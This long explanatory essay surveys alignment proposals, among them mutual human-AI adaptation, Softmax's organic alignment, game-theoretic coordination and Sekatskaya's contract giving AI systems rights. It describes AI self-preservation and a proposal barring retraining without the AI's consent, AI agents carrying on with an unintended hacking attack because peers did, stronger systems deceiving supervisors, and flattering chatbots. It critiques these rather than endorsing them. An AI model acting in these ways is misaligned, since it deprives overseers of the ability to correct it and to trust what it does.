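| Building values into AI | Trained the model before release | Adjusted it during use, in exchanges with users |
| Checking the result | Ran automatic tests | Had people take part in the evaluation |
| Helping people understand AI | Explained why an AI made a particular decision | Taught general skills for understanding and questioning AI |
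| Working with AI | Treated the AI as an assistant less able than the person | Studied AI as able as the person, or more so |

Shen and colleagues also found little research on how AI changes behaviour and relationships across a society. The more familiar work of fitting AI to people had gaps too. The team listed 69 human values, most of them from a standard psychological theory. For more than 20 of these, including health, family security and protecting the environment, they found no papers.

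The team left out studies of games, physical robots, voice assistants and self-driving cars, where people and machines often have to learn each other's habits. The shortage they found in work on long-term interaction therefore applies to research on text-based language models up to the start of 2024, and may not hold for AI research in general. The shortage also doesn't show that the topic matters. To support that claim, the team argued that many problems appear only once people use a system. They cited an experiment in which explanations that developers thought effective did not help ordinary users spot an AI's errors. They also cited a study in which writing assistants changed how people wrote, so the next generation of assistants had to meet different needs.

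### What "aligning humans with AI" means

Shen and colleagues use "aligning humans with AI" to mean supporting "cognitive, behavioral, and societal adaptation" to AI. This includes teaching non-experts how AI systems work, helping them judge when to rely on one, and training them to notice bias. It also includes auditing systems after release and passing laws to restrict them. By this definition, a parliament that banned a harmful system would be aligning humans with AI. The phrase sounds like a demand for obedience, and most people would not take it to include such a ban.

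Learning when to trust a system is a good example of how much can depend on the human side. Suppose a doctor reads two kinds of scan in equal numbers and gets 75 percent of each kind right. An AI gets 90 percent of the first kind right but only 60 percent of the second. If the doctor always follows the AI, the overall score is

$$\frac{90 + 60}{2} = 75 \text{ percent,}$$

the same as if the doctor never used it. If the doctor learns to follow it on the first kind of scan and ignore it on the second, the score is

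$$\frac{90 + 75}{2} = 82.5 \text{ percent.}$$

The AI has not changed, and the doctor still wants to read scans correctly. All the improvement comes from the doctor understanding the AI better.

A defender of matching could accept this kind of adjustment without changing their view. The woman in the paperclip game also changed what she did to suit the robot, while her liking for paperclips stayed the same. So the mild version is mostly a list of jobs that researchers on matching have tended to leave to others, rather than a rival to matching. The list is useful because a well-trained system can still do harm when people trust it too much.

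The team also expects AI to influence what people value over the long term, and suggests that developers might forecast how values will change and prepare systems to adapt in advance. This is risky. Suppose a company predicts that people will care less about privacy in five years and designs its assistant to treat privacy as a minor matter. Its users get used to this, and in five years they do care less. The forecast looks accurate, but the company can't tell how much of the change its assistant caused.

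The team does call for safeguards against AI that seeks power or misleads people, including ways for human operators to override it. Even so, the movement's language has become more symmetrical. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), a workshop proposal from a partly different team, describes a process in which "humans and AI co-adapt". That wording no longer makes clear whether people are adapting their skills or their values.

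### Can anyone "solve" alignment?

In a second review, computer scientists and a psychologist also came to see alignment as a process. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) wrote *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* to find out what researchers mean by "value alignment", because many papers define it loosely or not at all. They searched a large database for computer-science papers published up to November 2023, screened the 734 results down to 128, and added 44 from the bibliographies of those papers. One researcher then labelled passages in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172, and in the full text of 85.

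The researcher created the labels along the way and grouped them into six themes: the reasons for studying alignment, its difficulties, values themselves, how humans and machines think, how they work in teams, and how to design systems. McKinlay and colleagues concluded that value alignment is "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents" aimed at expressing abstract values and putting them into practice in varied settings. This requires managing the mental limits of both humans and machines and balancing the conflicting demands of groups with different values.

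This definition is a proposal, not a report of what most researchers think. The review included only papers that discuss the difficulty of getting humans *and* machines to behave in aligned ways, which favours papers that already see two parties to the problem. The team also excluded papers mainly about governing AI or about its moral status from the full reading, though both subjects bear on who should adapt to whom.

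*Ongoing* and *two-way* are also separate claims. Keeping a telescope on a star takes continual adjustment, but only the telescope moves. Two parents choosing a name for their baby may both compromise, but they stop adjusting once they agree.

The best-known comparisons in this debate blur the two claims. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that alignment is the wrong kind of thing to solve. (A category mistake treats something as if it belonged to a kind it doesn't, as in asking what colour Tuesday is.) The essay imagines a team publishing a paper called "Alignment is All You Need", after which everybody lives happily with their artificial friends. It compares this to expecting a paper on "How to Achieve Permanent Marital Bliss", because alignment, like marriage, will need continuing work.

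The argument has two parts. The first is that "what we want" has no single meaning. A system could follow its users, its company's shareholders, a democratic majority, its developers or some objective morality, and these will conflict. Following users already went wrong in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because training on users' approval had made the model flatter people excessively, although many users rated the updated model highly.

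The second part of the case is that both sides keep changing. Someone married for 20 years may hold only some of the values they had at the wedding, and couples who stay happy keep renegotiating. Parents never finish aligning their children either. A child who dutifully goes to synagogue may become an atheist at college, and a twelve-year-old who seems well behaved may be deleting the browser history. The essay suggests renaming the field "Successfully Navigating AI Co-evolution", which is clumsier than "alignment" but includes both parties.

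Only some of these comparisons support mutual adjustment. Spouses adapt to each other, and neither is the standard for the other. Parents also learn from their children, but most would reject the idea of meeting a ten-year-old halfway on bedtime, homework and honesty. The essay also mentions central banks, which keep adjusting interest rates to a changing economy, but that is constant work rather than a relationship.

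The essay is right that no single paper will end the need for upkeep, but some problems within that upkeep can still be solved. Public health needs constant work, for example, yet vaccination eradicated smallpox. Christiano's question, whether an AI is trying to do what its operator wants, may also be a solvable problem. A training method that reliably produced AIs that try to do so would stay useful however often their operators changed their minds. The essay gives good reasons to expect disagreement and change, but these aren't reasons to think that no such method exists.

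The twelve-year-old with the deleted history also shows why renegotiation isn't enough. A parent who doesn't know what the child is doing has nothing to renegotiate. Similarly, people who want to keep adjusting their relationship with an AI first need some way to tell whether it is being honest with them, and that looks much more like a technical problem. The essay points to another difficulty. Its author struggles to keep ten-year-olds in line despite being smarter and more powerful than they are, and a very advanced AI would have those advantages over people.

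### Cells in a body

Softmax, a company co-founded by Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, has a much more ambitious idea of what people and AI could become. Its *Align to flourish* defines alignment as sharing fundamental goals. In what the company calls organic alignment, individuals who depend on each other come to share one overarching goal, the flourishing of the group as a whole. The company models this on the body, where a liver cell and a muscle cell do different jobs, but both ultimately work for the health of the organism. Softmax hopes to create the same relation among "all people, both human and digital".

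The company contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which the AI follows someone's orders or rules. Hierarchy fails when the person in charge or the rules are wrong, and the company thinks this becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter. It calls hierarchy a trap that "works best when the AI is weak and you need it least". An organically aligned agent would instead get better at aligning itself as it became more intelligent.

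Softmax is developing the idea by running simulations in simple, game-like worlds. Each agent has to learn a useful role while the others are learning theirs, so what counts as useful keeps changing. If a small group succeeds, the researchers plan to treat it as one larger agent and have it learn to work with other groups. They would repeat this at larger and larger scales until the agents can join with humans.

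People therefore enter the plan last. By then the agents would have a long history of getting along with each other, but in worlds with no human needs or expectations to meet. The most important safety question is whether they would also get along with humans, and success in the earlier stages would provide little evidence about that.

In an online exchange about the plan, Shear compared failures of hierarchy to coups, in which a subordinate stops obeying and takes over, and failures of organic alignment to cancer, in which one member grows at the expense of the rest. Organic alignment requires every agent to keep itself aligned all the time, and every step can go wrong. Bodies survive this risk because most cells are good at staying in line and an immune system deals with those that don't. Shear expects groups of AI systems to need something similar, and regards an AI that tries to take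 sole control of the world as already cancerous.

The person questioning Shear pointed out that an immune system works only if defence can keep up with attack. If a single AI could do more damage than all the others could prevent, calling it a cancer would not help. Shear's answer about cells and immune systems explains how bodies cope, but it gives no reason to expect the same balance between AI systems. The critic also argued that evolution's reliance on organic alignment is weak evidence that top-down design works badly, since evolution cannot design anything from the top down.

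Other readers worried that organic alignment could end badly, as it did for some human groups that ended up under Stalin or Mao. They also worried that AI systems that thought of themselves as parts of a greater whole might come to regard humans as parasites on it. An immune system would then make things worse by attacking humans.

One critic wanted AI systems that follow a written specification and accept correction, and could not see how this approach would produce them. Softmax's side replied that it would not, by design. They argued that any specification of goodness is a simplified model that will fail in circumstances far from those its writers had in mind. A perfectly obedient AI would be no safer, because someone would eventually give it a bad order or express a wish badly. In their view, the only stable outcome is an AI that sees itself as part of human civilisation and chooses to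 care about it.

The first half of that answer is persuasive. But an AI's care for civilisation would also come from training in limited circumstances, and it could fail in unfamiliar ones, just as a written rule could. If it did, people would want to correct the system but would already have given up the ability to do so.

The comparison with cells is also weak because people and AI systems lack the common interest that a body's cells have. Nearly all of those cells descend from one fertilised egg and carry almost the same genes, and most can pass those genes on only if the whole body reproduces. Evolution gave them this common interest before they had to cooperate on anything. A healthy body also discards billions of cells a day for the good of the whole, so anyone invited to join a larger organism could reasonably worry about being discarded too. Softmax's side did say in its reply that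 an agent should care about the parts as well as the whole, but that is difficult when the good of the whole requires the loss of a part.

Organic alignment therefore fits awkwardly with the views of critics who object to a fixed target. It rejects the idea that only the AI has to adjust, but it keeps a single target for everyone, the flourishing of the group. In one respect it requires more agreement than intent alignment does, because an AI aligned in Christiano's sense can serve two operators who want completely different things. Under organic alignment, the late-night pianist and the sleepless neighbour would both have to come to care about the life of the building.

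### Shaping values together

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, ask people to change more directly. For AI far more intelligent than humans, one common proposal is to have weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, but a stronger system might deceive its supervisor or see no reason to keep learning from it. They conclude that people cannot simply impose their values on such a system, and that humans and AI should together shape the values of the society they share. To keep up, they write, "human values themselves need to be adaptable."

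Zeng and colleagues' plan combines outside supervision with inner motives. Automated tests would look for differences between an AI's values and people's, then explain and correct them, with humans making the final decision. Developers would also give the AI a sense of self and build empathy on top of it, so that it would look after people without orders. They base this second part on an account of how morality evolved in mammals, in which care for offspring came first and then spread to mates, relatives and the wider group.

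They want both inner motives and supervision because an AI that is good at working out what someone believes and wants can serve that person better, but can also deceive them better. The inner motives are supposed to make the AI serve people, and supervision is there in case they fail. This is sensible, but nobody yet knows how to build the sense of self that the inner motives depend on.

The proposal is less of a partnership than its name suggests, because people keep the final decision and the AI is to put human interests first in moral dilemmas. Yet under the proposal, people should also be ready to adjust their own values after learning the AI's. Suppose the tests show that an AI cares much more about insects than most people do. Engineers could treat this as a fault and correct it, or the public could treat it as a moral insight and learn from it. Both responses fit the proposal, but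 choosing between them is difficult.

Letting humans make the final decision does protect them, but the protection weakens as the plan succeeds. After 30 years of shaping values together with AI, the people deciding would hold values that AI had helped to form. They might approve of something they would once have opposed. That could be moral progress, as when people came to reject slavery, or the result of long persuasion, and their approval alone wouldn't show which.

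In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, the historian Dagomar Degroot (2026) accepts that AI should serve human needs, but argues that humanity should also align itself with the needs of AI. As machines become more capable, Degroot sees disturbing echoes of imperialism and colonialism in how people exploit them. Alignment might then mean helping machines to understand what, or perhaps who, they are. Degroot expects people to benefit too, since they may have to share the world with minds more capable than their own.

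This directly challenges Russell's claim that a robot has no interests of its own. Whether it succeeds depends largely on whether AI systems have needs in the sense that matters morally. A car needs oil, but nobody wrongs the car by letting it run dry. Degroot argues that the parallels with colonialism should change how people think about alignment even if machines can never truly think like people. But if machines have no morally relevant needs, the history doesn't mean that people owe them anything. People can only take it as a warning about their own habits, such as deciding too quickly that whoever does the work doesn't count.

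### Who gives way?

Mutual adjustment sounds fair, but two parties can both adjust while one of them does most of the moving. Suppose a person and an AI disagree about how much privacy matters, on a scale from 0 to 100. The person starts at $h_0 = 80$ and the AI at $a_0 = 40$. In each round of contact the person moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the AI, and the AI moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the person. They end up agreeing at

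$$\frac{\beta h_0 + \alpha a_0}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

| Person's fraction $\alpha$ | AI's fraction $\beta$ | Where they agree | How far the person moved | Gap after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 70 | 10 | About 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 50 | 30 | About 3 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 40 | 40 | About 24 |

In the first two rows, the person and the AI come together equally fast, so a researcher who measured only their agreement would score both cases the same. But the person in the second row has given up three times as much. In the third row the AI never moves, so the person eventually makes the whole adjustment, however slowly.

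Present chatbots have something in common with the third row. A chatbot can adapt to a user during a conversation and may keep notes for the next one, but the underlying model changes only when its developers train it again. It also talks to millions of people who disagree with each other, so it can't move towards all of them at once. Most of the moving could therefore fall to people without anyone having asked them to give way. (How far people really do move is a question for experiments, which come later.)

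Advocates of mutual adjustment have a good reply to the charge that they are quietly demanding that people adapt to AI. People will change in response to AI whatever researchers call their field, as they did with cars and television. A rule that only the AI should adapt doesn't prevent this, and it may keep people from noticing. Naming the human changes at least lets people study them and object. This supports the research that Shen and colleagues want, but it doesn't justify any particular change.

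Whether a change is acceptable also depends on what is changing. When the doctor learned which scans to trust the AI with, the change was an improvement judged by the doctor's own aim of reading scans correctly. There may be no such test for a change in values. As in an assistance game where $\theta$ can change, somebody has to choose between the old values and the new ones, and mutual adjustment doesn't provide a third standard for choosing.

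That leaves the question of who should decide. Shen and colleagues suggest democratic methods for combining people's values, and Zeng and colleagues reserve the final word for humans. Both ideas suit explicit decisions, such as whether schools should use AI tutors. They suit gradual change less well, because people don't vote on shifts such as slowly coming to care less about privacy. People could still agree in advance to limit how far the two sides adjust to each other, for example by forbidding an assistant to argue for its own views on certain subjects.

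Softmax would reject the question because it thinks anyone placed in charge will eventually be wrong. That is a fair warning about rulers, but letting everyone adapt freely doesn't put the parties on equal terms. Nobody is in charge in the calculation above, yet the party that adapts least keeps most of what it started with.

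## The case for agreed terms between parties with different values

When people and AI adjust to each other, whoever gives way more easily can lose most of what they valued. Supporters of agreed terms propose that the parties keep their values and look for rules that leave each better off, as when a pianist agrees with the neighbors to stop playing at ten.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives this idea some support. Two of its simplest games show that parties can coordinate while wanting different things, and that sharing all their values doesn't guarantee coordination.

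### Same values, different values

Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each has to pick a side. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise crash. Each cell of the table gives the first driver's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First driver keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First driver keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

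The drivers rank the four outcomes the same way, and neither would gain by cheating. But they still have no way to know which side to choose, because both sides work equally well. If each tosses a coin, they crash half the time. Caring more about each other wouldn't help, since each would only be more anxious to match whatever the other was about to pick.

People can coordinate without changing their values. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a place. Many chose Grand Central Station because they expected the other person to think of it too. The philosopher David Lewis built on this work in *Convention* (1969) and stressed that a convention is partly arbitrary, since another way of acting would have worked as well. Swedish drivers switched from the left side of the road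 to the right in 1967. They all had to switch on the same morning, but they didn't need new values to do it.

An AI system could therefore share people's values completely and still do harm. A self-driving car that cared about safety exactly as much as its passengers do would be dangerous in France if it had only learned to drive in Britain. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) includes local driving conventions among the things such a car has to understand. It also reports that cars that did well among other self-driving cars struggled with human drivers, who assert themselves by inching forward at junctions. In the paperclip game, the woman and the robot likewise shared a reward but still needed a convention for reading her signal.

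In the second game, two colleagues have to choose a language for a meeting. Both speak English and French, but the first is more comfortable in English and the second in French.

| | Second colleague speaks English | Second colleague speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| First colleague speaks English | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First colleague speaks French | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose two colleagues, one who prefers English and one who prefers French, must each choose a language for a meeting. They want different outcomes, but each would rather use the other's language than not share one. Each scores 2 if they both use his or her favourite, 1 if they both use the other's, and 0 if they choose differently. If they agree on English, the French speaker can't gain by switching alone. Without an agreement, they may do badly. If each chooses their own favourite two-thirds of the time, neither can do better by changing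 those odds alone, yet they choose the same language only four times in nine and each averages 2/3. A firm agreement gives even the less favoured colleague 1, and taking turns gives each an average of 1.5.

So matched values are neither sufficient nor necessary for coordination. ("Matched" here means that the parties rank outcomes alike. Two people who both want the last slice of cake value the same thing, and that is why they quarrel.)

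To agree on terms, the parties need some interest in common. Dafoe and colleagues divide games into those of pure common interest, those with mixed motives, and those of pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Cooperation is impossible only in pure conflict, which they think is rare. There are 144 different games for two players with two options each, if games are distinguished only by how the players rank the results, and the great majority contain some common interest. This is a weak guide to AI, though, because dealings between people and machines may not be spread evenly across those games.

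The two games are also unusually easy because once the drivers or the colleagues have settled on something, neither gains by breaking the agreement alone. The pianist might well gain by playing until half past ten and hoping the neighbour lets it go, so that agreement needs some other support, such as a landlord or the wish to stay on good terms. If the pianist cared about the neighbour's sleep as much as the neighbour does, the pianist wouldn't be tempted to break it. Matching values therefore has an advantage here, though it isn't the only way to coordinate.

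### Agreements among people that AI has to keep

In most versions of the idea, people make the agreement among themselves and AI systems have to keep to it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the main task for theorists is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true ones.

A rival approach is to add up everybody's preferences. If $U_i(x)$ is how good outcome $x$ is for person $i$, the AI would maximise

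$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x),$$

where the weights $w_i$ set how much each person counts. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that an AI has to work this way if its preferences and everyone else's meet certain standards of consistency, and if it prefers whatever everybody prefers. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think this is the wrong goal. To use the formula, somebody has to compare how much an outcome matters to different people, and the mathematics can't justify any particular comparison. They add that no company with a realistic chance of building such an impartial system has an incentive to do it, and that whoever ran it would hold immense power.

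Adding up gains and losses can also treat individuals badly. Suppose an AI system manages a block of flats and is deciding whether to allow music in the courtyard on summer nights. Ten households would each gain 2 from the music, and one household with a newborn would lose 15. The total is $10 \times 2 - 15 = 5$, which favours the music. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have developers justify an AI's standards to each person "on grounds that none can reasonably reject", a test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. The baby's parents could reasonably reject late music, since they would lose 15 with it and no other household would lose more than 2 without it. They might accept music until eight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, which most users might enjoy but copyright holders could still veto.

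They also want different standards for different roles. A chatbot should avoid harmful language, and a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. They think current training already works this way, though developers misleadingly describe it as learning people's preferences. Developers usually ask the raters who compare a chatbot's answers which one is more helpful or more truthful, not which one they would like for themselves. A rater who enjoys gossip may still mark down an answer that invents some. The raters' choices are therefore evidence of a standard for assistants, and the model learns that standard.

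Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch a good general assistant. It would not assume that it knows what someone wants. If someone had to choose between two careers, it would help them understand the options without pretending to know which was better. It would let people's values grow without manipulating them, and it would refuse to harm others directly. This refusal fills a gap in intent alignment, under which the pianist's assistant has no duty to the neighbour unless the pianist wants it to. The rule against manipulation is harder to apply, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious which influences on a person's values are acceptable.

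An agreed standard can go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a model keeps following a "static snapshot" of raters' judgments while its users and the world change. An agreed standard would have the same problem unless people renegotiated it from time to time.

People may also fail to agree on terms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that this often causes little trouble, since two families who want different things from a homework tutor can each have their own. Where an AI does affect other people badly, they hope everyone will at least accept minimum safety standards, and they expect rules to be easier to agree on than a ranking of every possible outcome. They would also let AI systems follow norms that people *would* accept if they negotiated. Nobody would then have to hold the negotiation, but somebody would have to predict its result, and might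 predict one that suits them. Yudkowsky's proposal to work out what humanity would want has the same difficulty on a far larger scale.

### Fair claims and workable rules

An AI often affects people it doesn't work for. A letting agent's AI might screen applicants for a flat exactly as the agent intends. The applicants gave it no instructions, but some of them will miss out on a home because of it. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that standard accounts of alignment neglect such people. Developers may aim for AI that follows its users' intentions, or for AI that is helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling argue that neither aim gives enough guidance when several parties are involved, or takes seriously the need to justify the AI's actions to everyone they affect. They see alignment as the fair treatment of claims. In their view, an AI should follow principles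 that come out of a fair process, and those principles may vary by setting.

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) ask how societies hold together when their members never stop disagreeing. They answer that people share a sense of what is appropriate in a given situation. Members of a parliament, for example, may disagree about nearly everything and still follow its rules of debate. The paper defines a norm as behaviour that a community, by convention, encourages with approval or discourages with disapproval. People can write down some norms, such as laws. They can recognise others, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, but cannot state them exactly.

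What counts as appropriate depends on the setting. A comedy-writing assistant may offer a mildly rude joke that would be inappropriate from a technical support assistant. An AI built to suit every setting has to suit the strictest one, so Leibo and colleagues think it will end up bland everywhere. They would prefer many specialised systems, each with standards that its own community can shape.

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) direct the argument at alignment research, much of which they claim rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that reasonable people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. They compare it with Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can drop and still get a consistent geometry. Dropping the axiom, they replace the question "How do we align AI with human values?"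 with "How can we live together?" They would give AI systems more information about their surroundings, let communities adjust the systems they use, and keep updating those systems in response to approval and disapproval. Users, developers, platforms and regulators would each have some authority over the systems.

Leibo and colleagues doubt moral convergence because many moral disagreements persist despite education, information and plenty of time to think. A believer in convergence can reply that nobody has ever had ideal conditions, so the claim that people would agree under them remains untested. That is true, but it doesn't help much with AI systems that people use now, under ordinary conditions. Leibo and colleagues are less convincing when they reject the line between fact and opinion, especially as they still allow that better information can settle some disagreements. The case for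 agreed terms doesn't depend on rejecting that line, since neighbours who disagree about what piano music is worth can still measure how loud it is.

A bigger problem is that people may not have reason to accept a stable arrangement. Leibo and colleagues list coercion, self-interest and habit, as well as belief that the rules are legitimate, among the things that keep societies stable. People may therefore obey a rule for years while resenting it. The 2024 paper acknowledges that appropriateness can support bad arrangements. Slave societies considered slavery appropriate, and in many workplaces today women get more than their share of the thankless tasks. Leibo and colleagues answer the charge of relativism by pointing out that researchers can rigorously study which methods of managing conflict work. But such research can't show whether a peaceful arrangement is also fair. Gabriel and Keeling's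 demand that rules be justifiable to everyone they affect is better suited to judging fairness.

Leibo and colleagues were also optimistic that AI would follow norms. Earlier researchers had worried about how to teach a cleaning robot to throw away a stray sweet wrapper but not a stray phone. Leibo and colleagues argued in their 2024 paper that language models already know the difference, and that their failures look more like forgetting which role they are meant to play. But a system can understand a norm and still break it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that the AI agents involved recognised that nobody intended the attack and carried on anyway. One wrote: "However task impossible,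 peers doing it. We should continue". The agent seems to have treated other agents' behaviour as a reason to continue, much as people do, which suggests that groups of AI systems could develop bad norms of their own.

Agreements among people change where the target comes from, but they don't replace the technical work of matching an AI to it. Once people have settled the terms, someone still has to build an AI that tries to keep them, and the AI still does all the adapting.

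### Agreements to which AI is a party

Making AI a party to the agreement is a larger step. Dafoe and colleagues take it in part by proposing a field called Cooperative AI, in which researchers would help people and machines improve their joint welfare. This requires an understanding of the other party, ways to communicate, credible commitments, and institutions to support them. In heavy traffic, for instance, one car might let another into its lane only if the second car can commit to crossing the lane rather than staying in it.

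Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" coordination, between an AI and the person it works for, from "horizontal" coordination, between parties whose preferences all count. Alignment research deals mainly with the vertical kind, where the person has priority, and Cooperative AI mainly with the horizontal kind. Cooperative AI takes everyone's basic preferences as given and asks what they can achieve together. If the pianist and the neighbour each had an assistant, the two assistants could negotiate the hours of practice. Each would have to be faithful to its own user, so this kind of cooperation depends on matching each assistant to its user. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that skill at cooperating helps some parties combine against others. Assistants that work for rival landlords might agree to raise the rent.

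Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, wants AI systems to be parties in their own right, rather than assistants that negotiate for somebody else. She begins by asking readers to imagine waking up as a highly intelligent being whose designers give it a set of values and the instruction "Align with them, or I will destroy you". She says her main reaction would be mistrust, and asks whether we should expect an AI to react differently.

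She describes three routes to alignment. The first is control, where people force an AI to accept their values. She expects this to fail because it gives a capable system a reason to pretend to accept them.

Sekatskaya's second route is natural alignment, where an AI comes to share human values by itself. If morality is objective in the way mathematics is, an AI might discover the same moral truths as people. It would then be obliged to disobey people who had got them wrong. Or useful norms might develop independently in any society whose members need each other, just as sharks and dolphins both developed streamlined bodies. But an AI able to rewrite itself could delete its moral sense when that sense stopped being useful. Sekatskaya replies with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people caring about babies. Decent people would refuse it even for a reward, because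 they value what it would destroy. An AI that identified with its values would refuse to delete them for the same reason. That seems right, but it doesn't show how to produce such an AI.

Her third route, contractual alignment, is meant to work even if natural alignment fails. In her Synthetic Social Contract, people and AI systems accept a shared legal system because each does better under it than in conflict. The legal system would judge AI systems by whether they obey the law, much as states judge citizens, and would not regulate their private thoughts.

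Sekatskaya sets five requirements for a system to be a party to agreed terms, all of them about what the system can do. She leaves out consciousness because she thinks nobody will settle that question soon.

| Requirement | What it means | Sekatskaya's view of current models |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | It keeps track of its own continued operation and protects it | They meet this to some degree |
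| Starting actions | It acts without waiting for a request | Most lack this, because developers build them to respond, but that is changing |
| Continuity over time | Its beliefs, intentions and dispositions carry forward | They have it within a conversation, but a full agent would need lasting memory |
| Responding to reasons | It can recognise a good reason to act differently and, in at least some situations, act on it | They arguably show some of this |
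| Stable personality | Its core values and ways of reasoning last, and change only in keeping with each other | They have early traits of this kind |

She regards agency as a matter of degree and places current models somewhere in the middle. Her proposal is therefore mostly about future systems.

A system with these capacities would also have to be free to use them. Under what she calls the Natural Agenthood Condition, an AI's character has to develop from within, through its own experience and reasoning. If developers overwrote its values without its consent, she would count this as manipulation, like hypnotising someone or operating on their brain. The Legal Agenthood Condition is that society recognises the AI as an agent. The contract would make deleting such an AI a crime and give it ownership of its weights (the numbers that training sets) and of the computers it needs. In return it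 would obey the law, pay taxes and answer for harm it caused. (Whether such rights could support a lasting bargain, and whether a much stronger AI would keep it, come later.)

Sekatskaya expects people to extend rights gradually, as each side shows it is trustworthy. She leaves open which systems would qualify and how to count agents that can copy themselves. The counting matters because if an AI made a million copies of itself overnight, the contract would have to specify whether they were one party or a million.

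The ban on overwriting an AI's values is the riskiest part of the plan. States can tolerate citizens with alarming private values because one person can usually do only limited damage before the police stop them. An AI with alarming values might do much more, and the contract would bar its developers from retraining it without its consent. Extending rights in stages reduces the risk, but at some stage people would have to give up the power to retrain the AI without its consent, and they would have only its past behaviour to judge it by.

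### Is a fair procedure just another target?

Critics of alignment object that it assumes a fixed target, but agreed terms may have one too. Großmann makes this point about Gabriel and Keeling's proposal. He finds it more plausible than the search for a single correct set of values, but says it "moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process."

He is right that choosing a procedure is partly choosing a result. Suppose nine residents vote on when the piano has to stop.

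| Number of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ten | Eleven | Midnight |
| 3 | Midnight | Eleven | Ten |
| 2 | Eleven | Midnight | Ten |

Three voting methods that all seem fair give different times for the piano to stop. If the option with the most first choices wins, the piano stops at ten. If the two leading options go to a second round, the residents who wanted eleven switch to midnight, which beats ten by 5 votes to 4. If the residents compare the options in pairs, eleven wins, beating ten by 5 to 4 and midnight by 6 to 3.

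Parties with different values may find it easier to agree on a procedure than on what is fair. Two people can divide a cake by having one cut it and the other choose, without first agreeing on what a fair share is. It also helps if they settle the procedure before they know whom it will favour. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested a strict form of this ignorance in five studies with 2,508 participants, who chose principles for an AI system. Some chose without knowing what position they themselves would hold. They more often chose principles that put the worst-off first, and more often endorsed them on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference, while political views and attitudes to risk did not.

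These results support both sides. A procedure can lead people with different interests towards the same principle, but anyone proposing it can now predict that it will favour the worst-off. So a fair procedure is still a target, though a less fixed one than a list of values, because the rules it produces can differ between places and be replaced later.

Agreed rules also need interpreting. "No piano after ten" doesn't settle whether an electric piano with headphones counts, or whether the rule applies on New Year's Eve. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites evidence that when people label data for AI training, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer in a substantial share of cases. Whoever applies them then has to use judgment, and in a working system that is the AI. Razeghi warns that an audit based on ready-made answers may miss how the AI uses this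 judgment, because some of its choices appear only in answers it writes itself.

Human laws have the same problem, and courts and appeals exist partly to deal with it. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* recommends something similar for AI, using public health officials as its model. Nobody elects them, but they work under elected governments and can give reasons that people can challenge. The paper therefore puts less weight on giving the public a part in training AI than on making AI answerable to the people it makes decisions about. This seems a better answer to Großmann than searching for the perfect procedure, since people can accept an imperfect one more easily if they can contest its results.

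### What would an AI bargain for?

If Russell is right that a robot has no interests of its own, an AI has nothing to bargain for. Bargaining depends on each party's outside option, which is what that party gets without an agreement. A tenant can bargain with a landlord because the tenant might move out and the landlord would lose the rent. If a system doesn't care whether it gets computing power or whether someone deletes it, no offer is better or worse for it than no deal.

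This objection applies to Sekatskaya's contract, but not to agreements among people or to assistants that bargain for their users. A lawyer can negotiate a divorce well without caring who keeps the house. Sekatskaya answers that behaviour is enough. If a system acts to preserve itself, people can offer it security whether or not it feels anything. Behaviour is a reasonable test of whether a bargain could work, but self-preservation alone isn't sufficient. An AI might resist deletion and ignore every offer, just as a chess program defends its king and can't be paid to lose. People could bargain only with a system that changed its behaviour in response to their offers and then kept its side of the agreement.

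A footnote in Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* suggests that people might have reason to give AI systems some control over their own values even if the systems have no moral status, because this could encourage cooperation. It also mentions not creating such systems as an alternative, especially if safer ones would bring similar benefits. This alternative is a serious challenge to the contract. Developers would have little reason to build the kind of AI that Sekatskaya's requirements describe, which people would need to bargain with, if they could get most of the benefits from systems without a drive to preserve themselves. Sekatskaya expects them to build it anyway, since a worldwide ban would be impossible to enforce.

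### When one party writes the other's values

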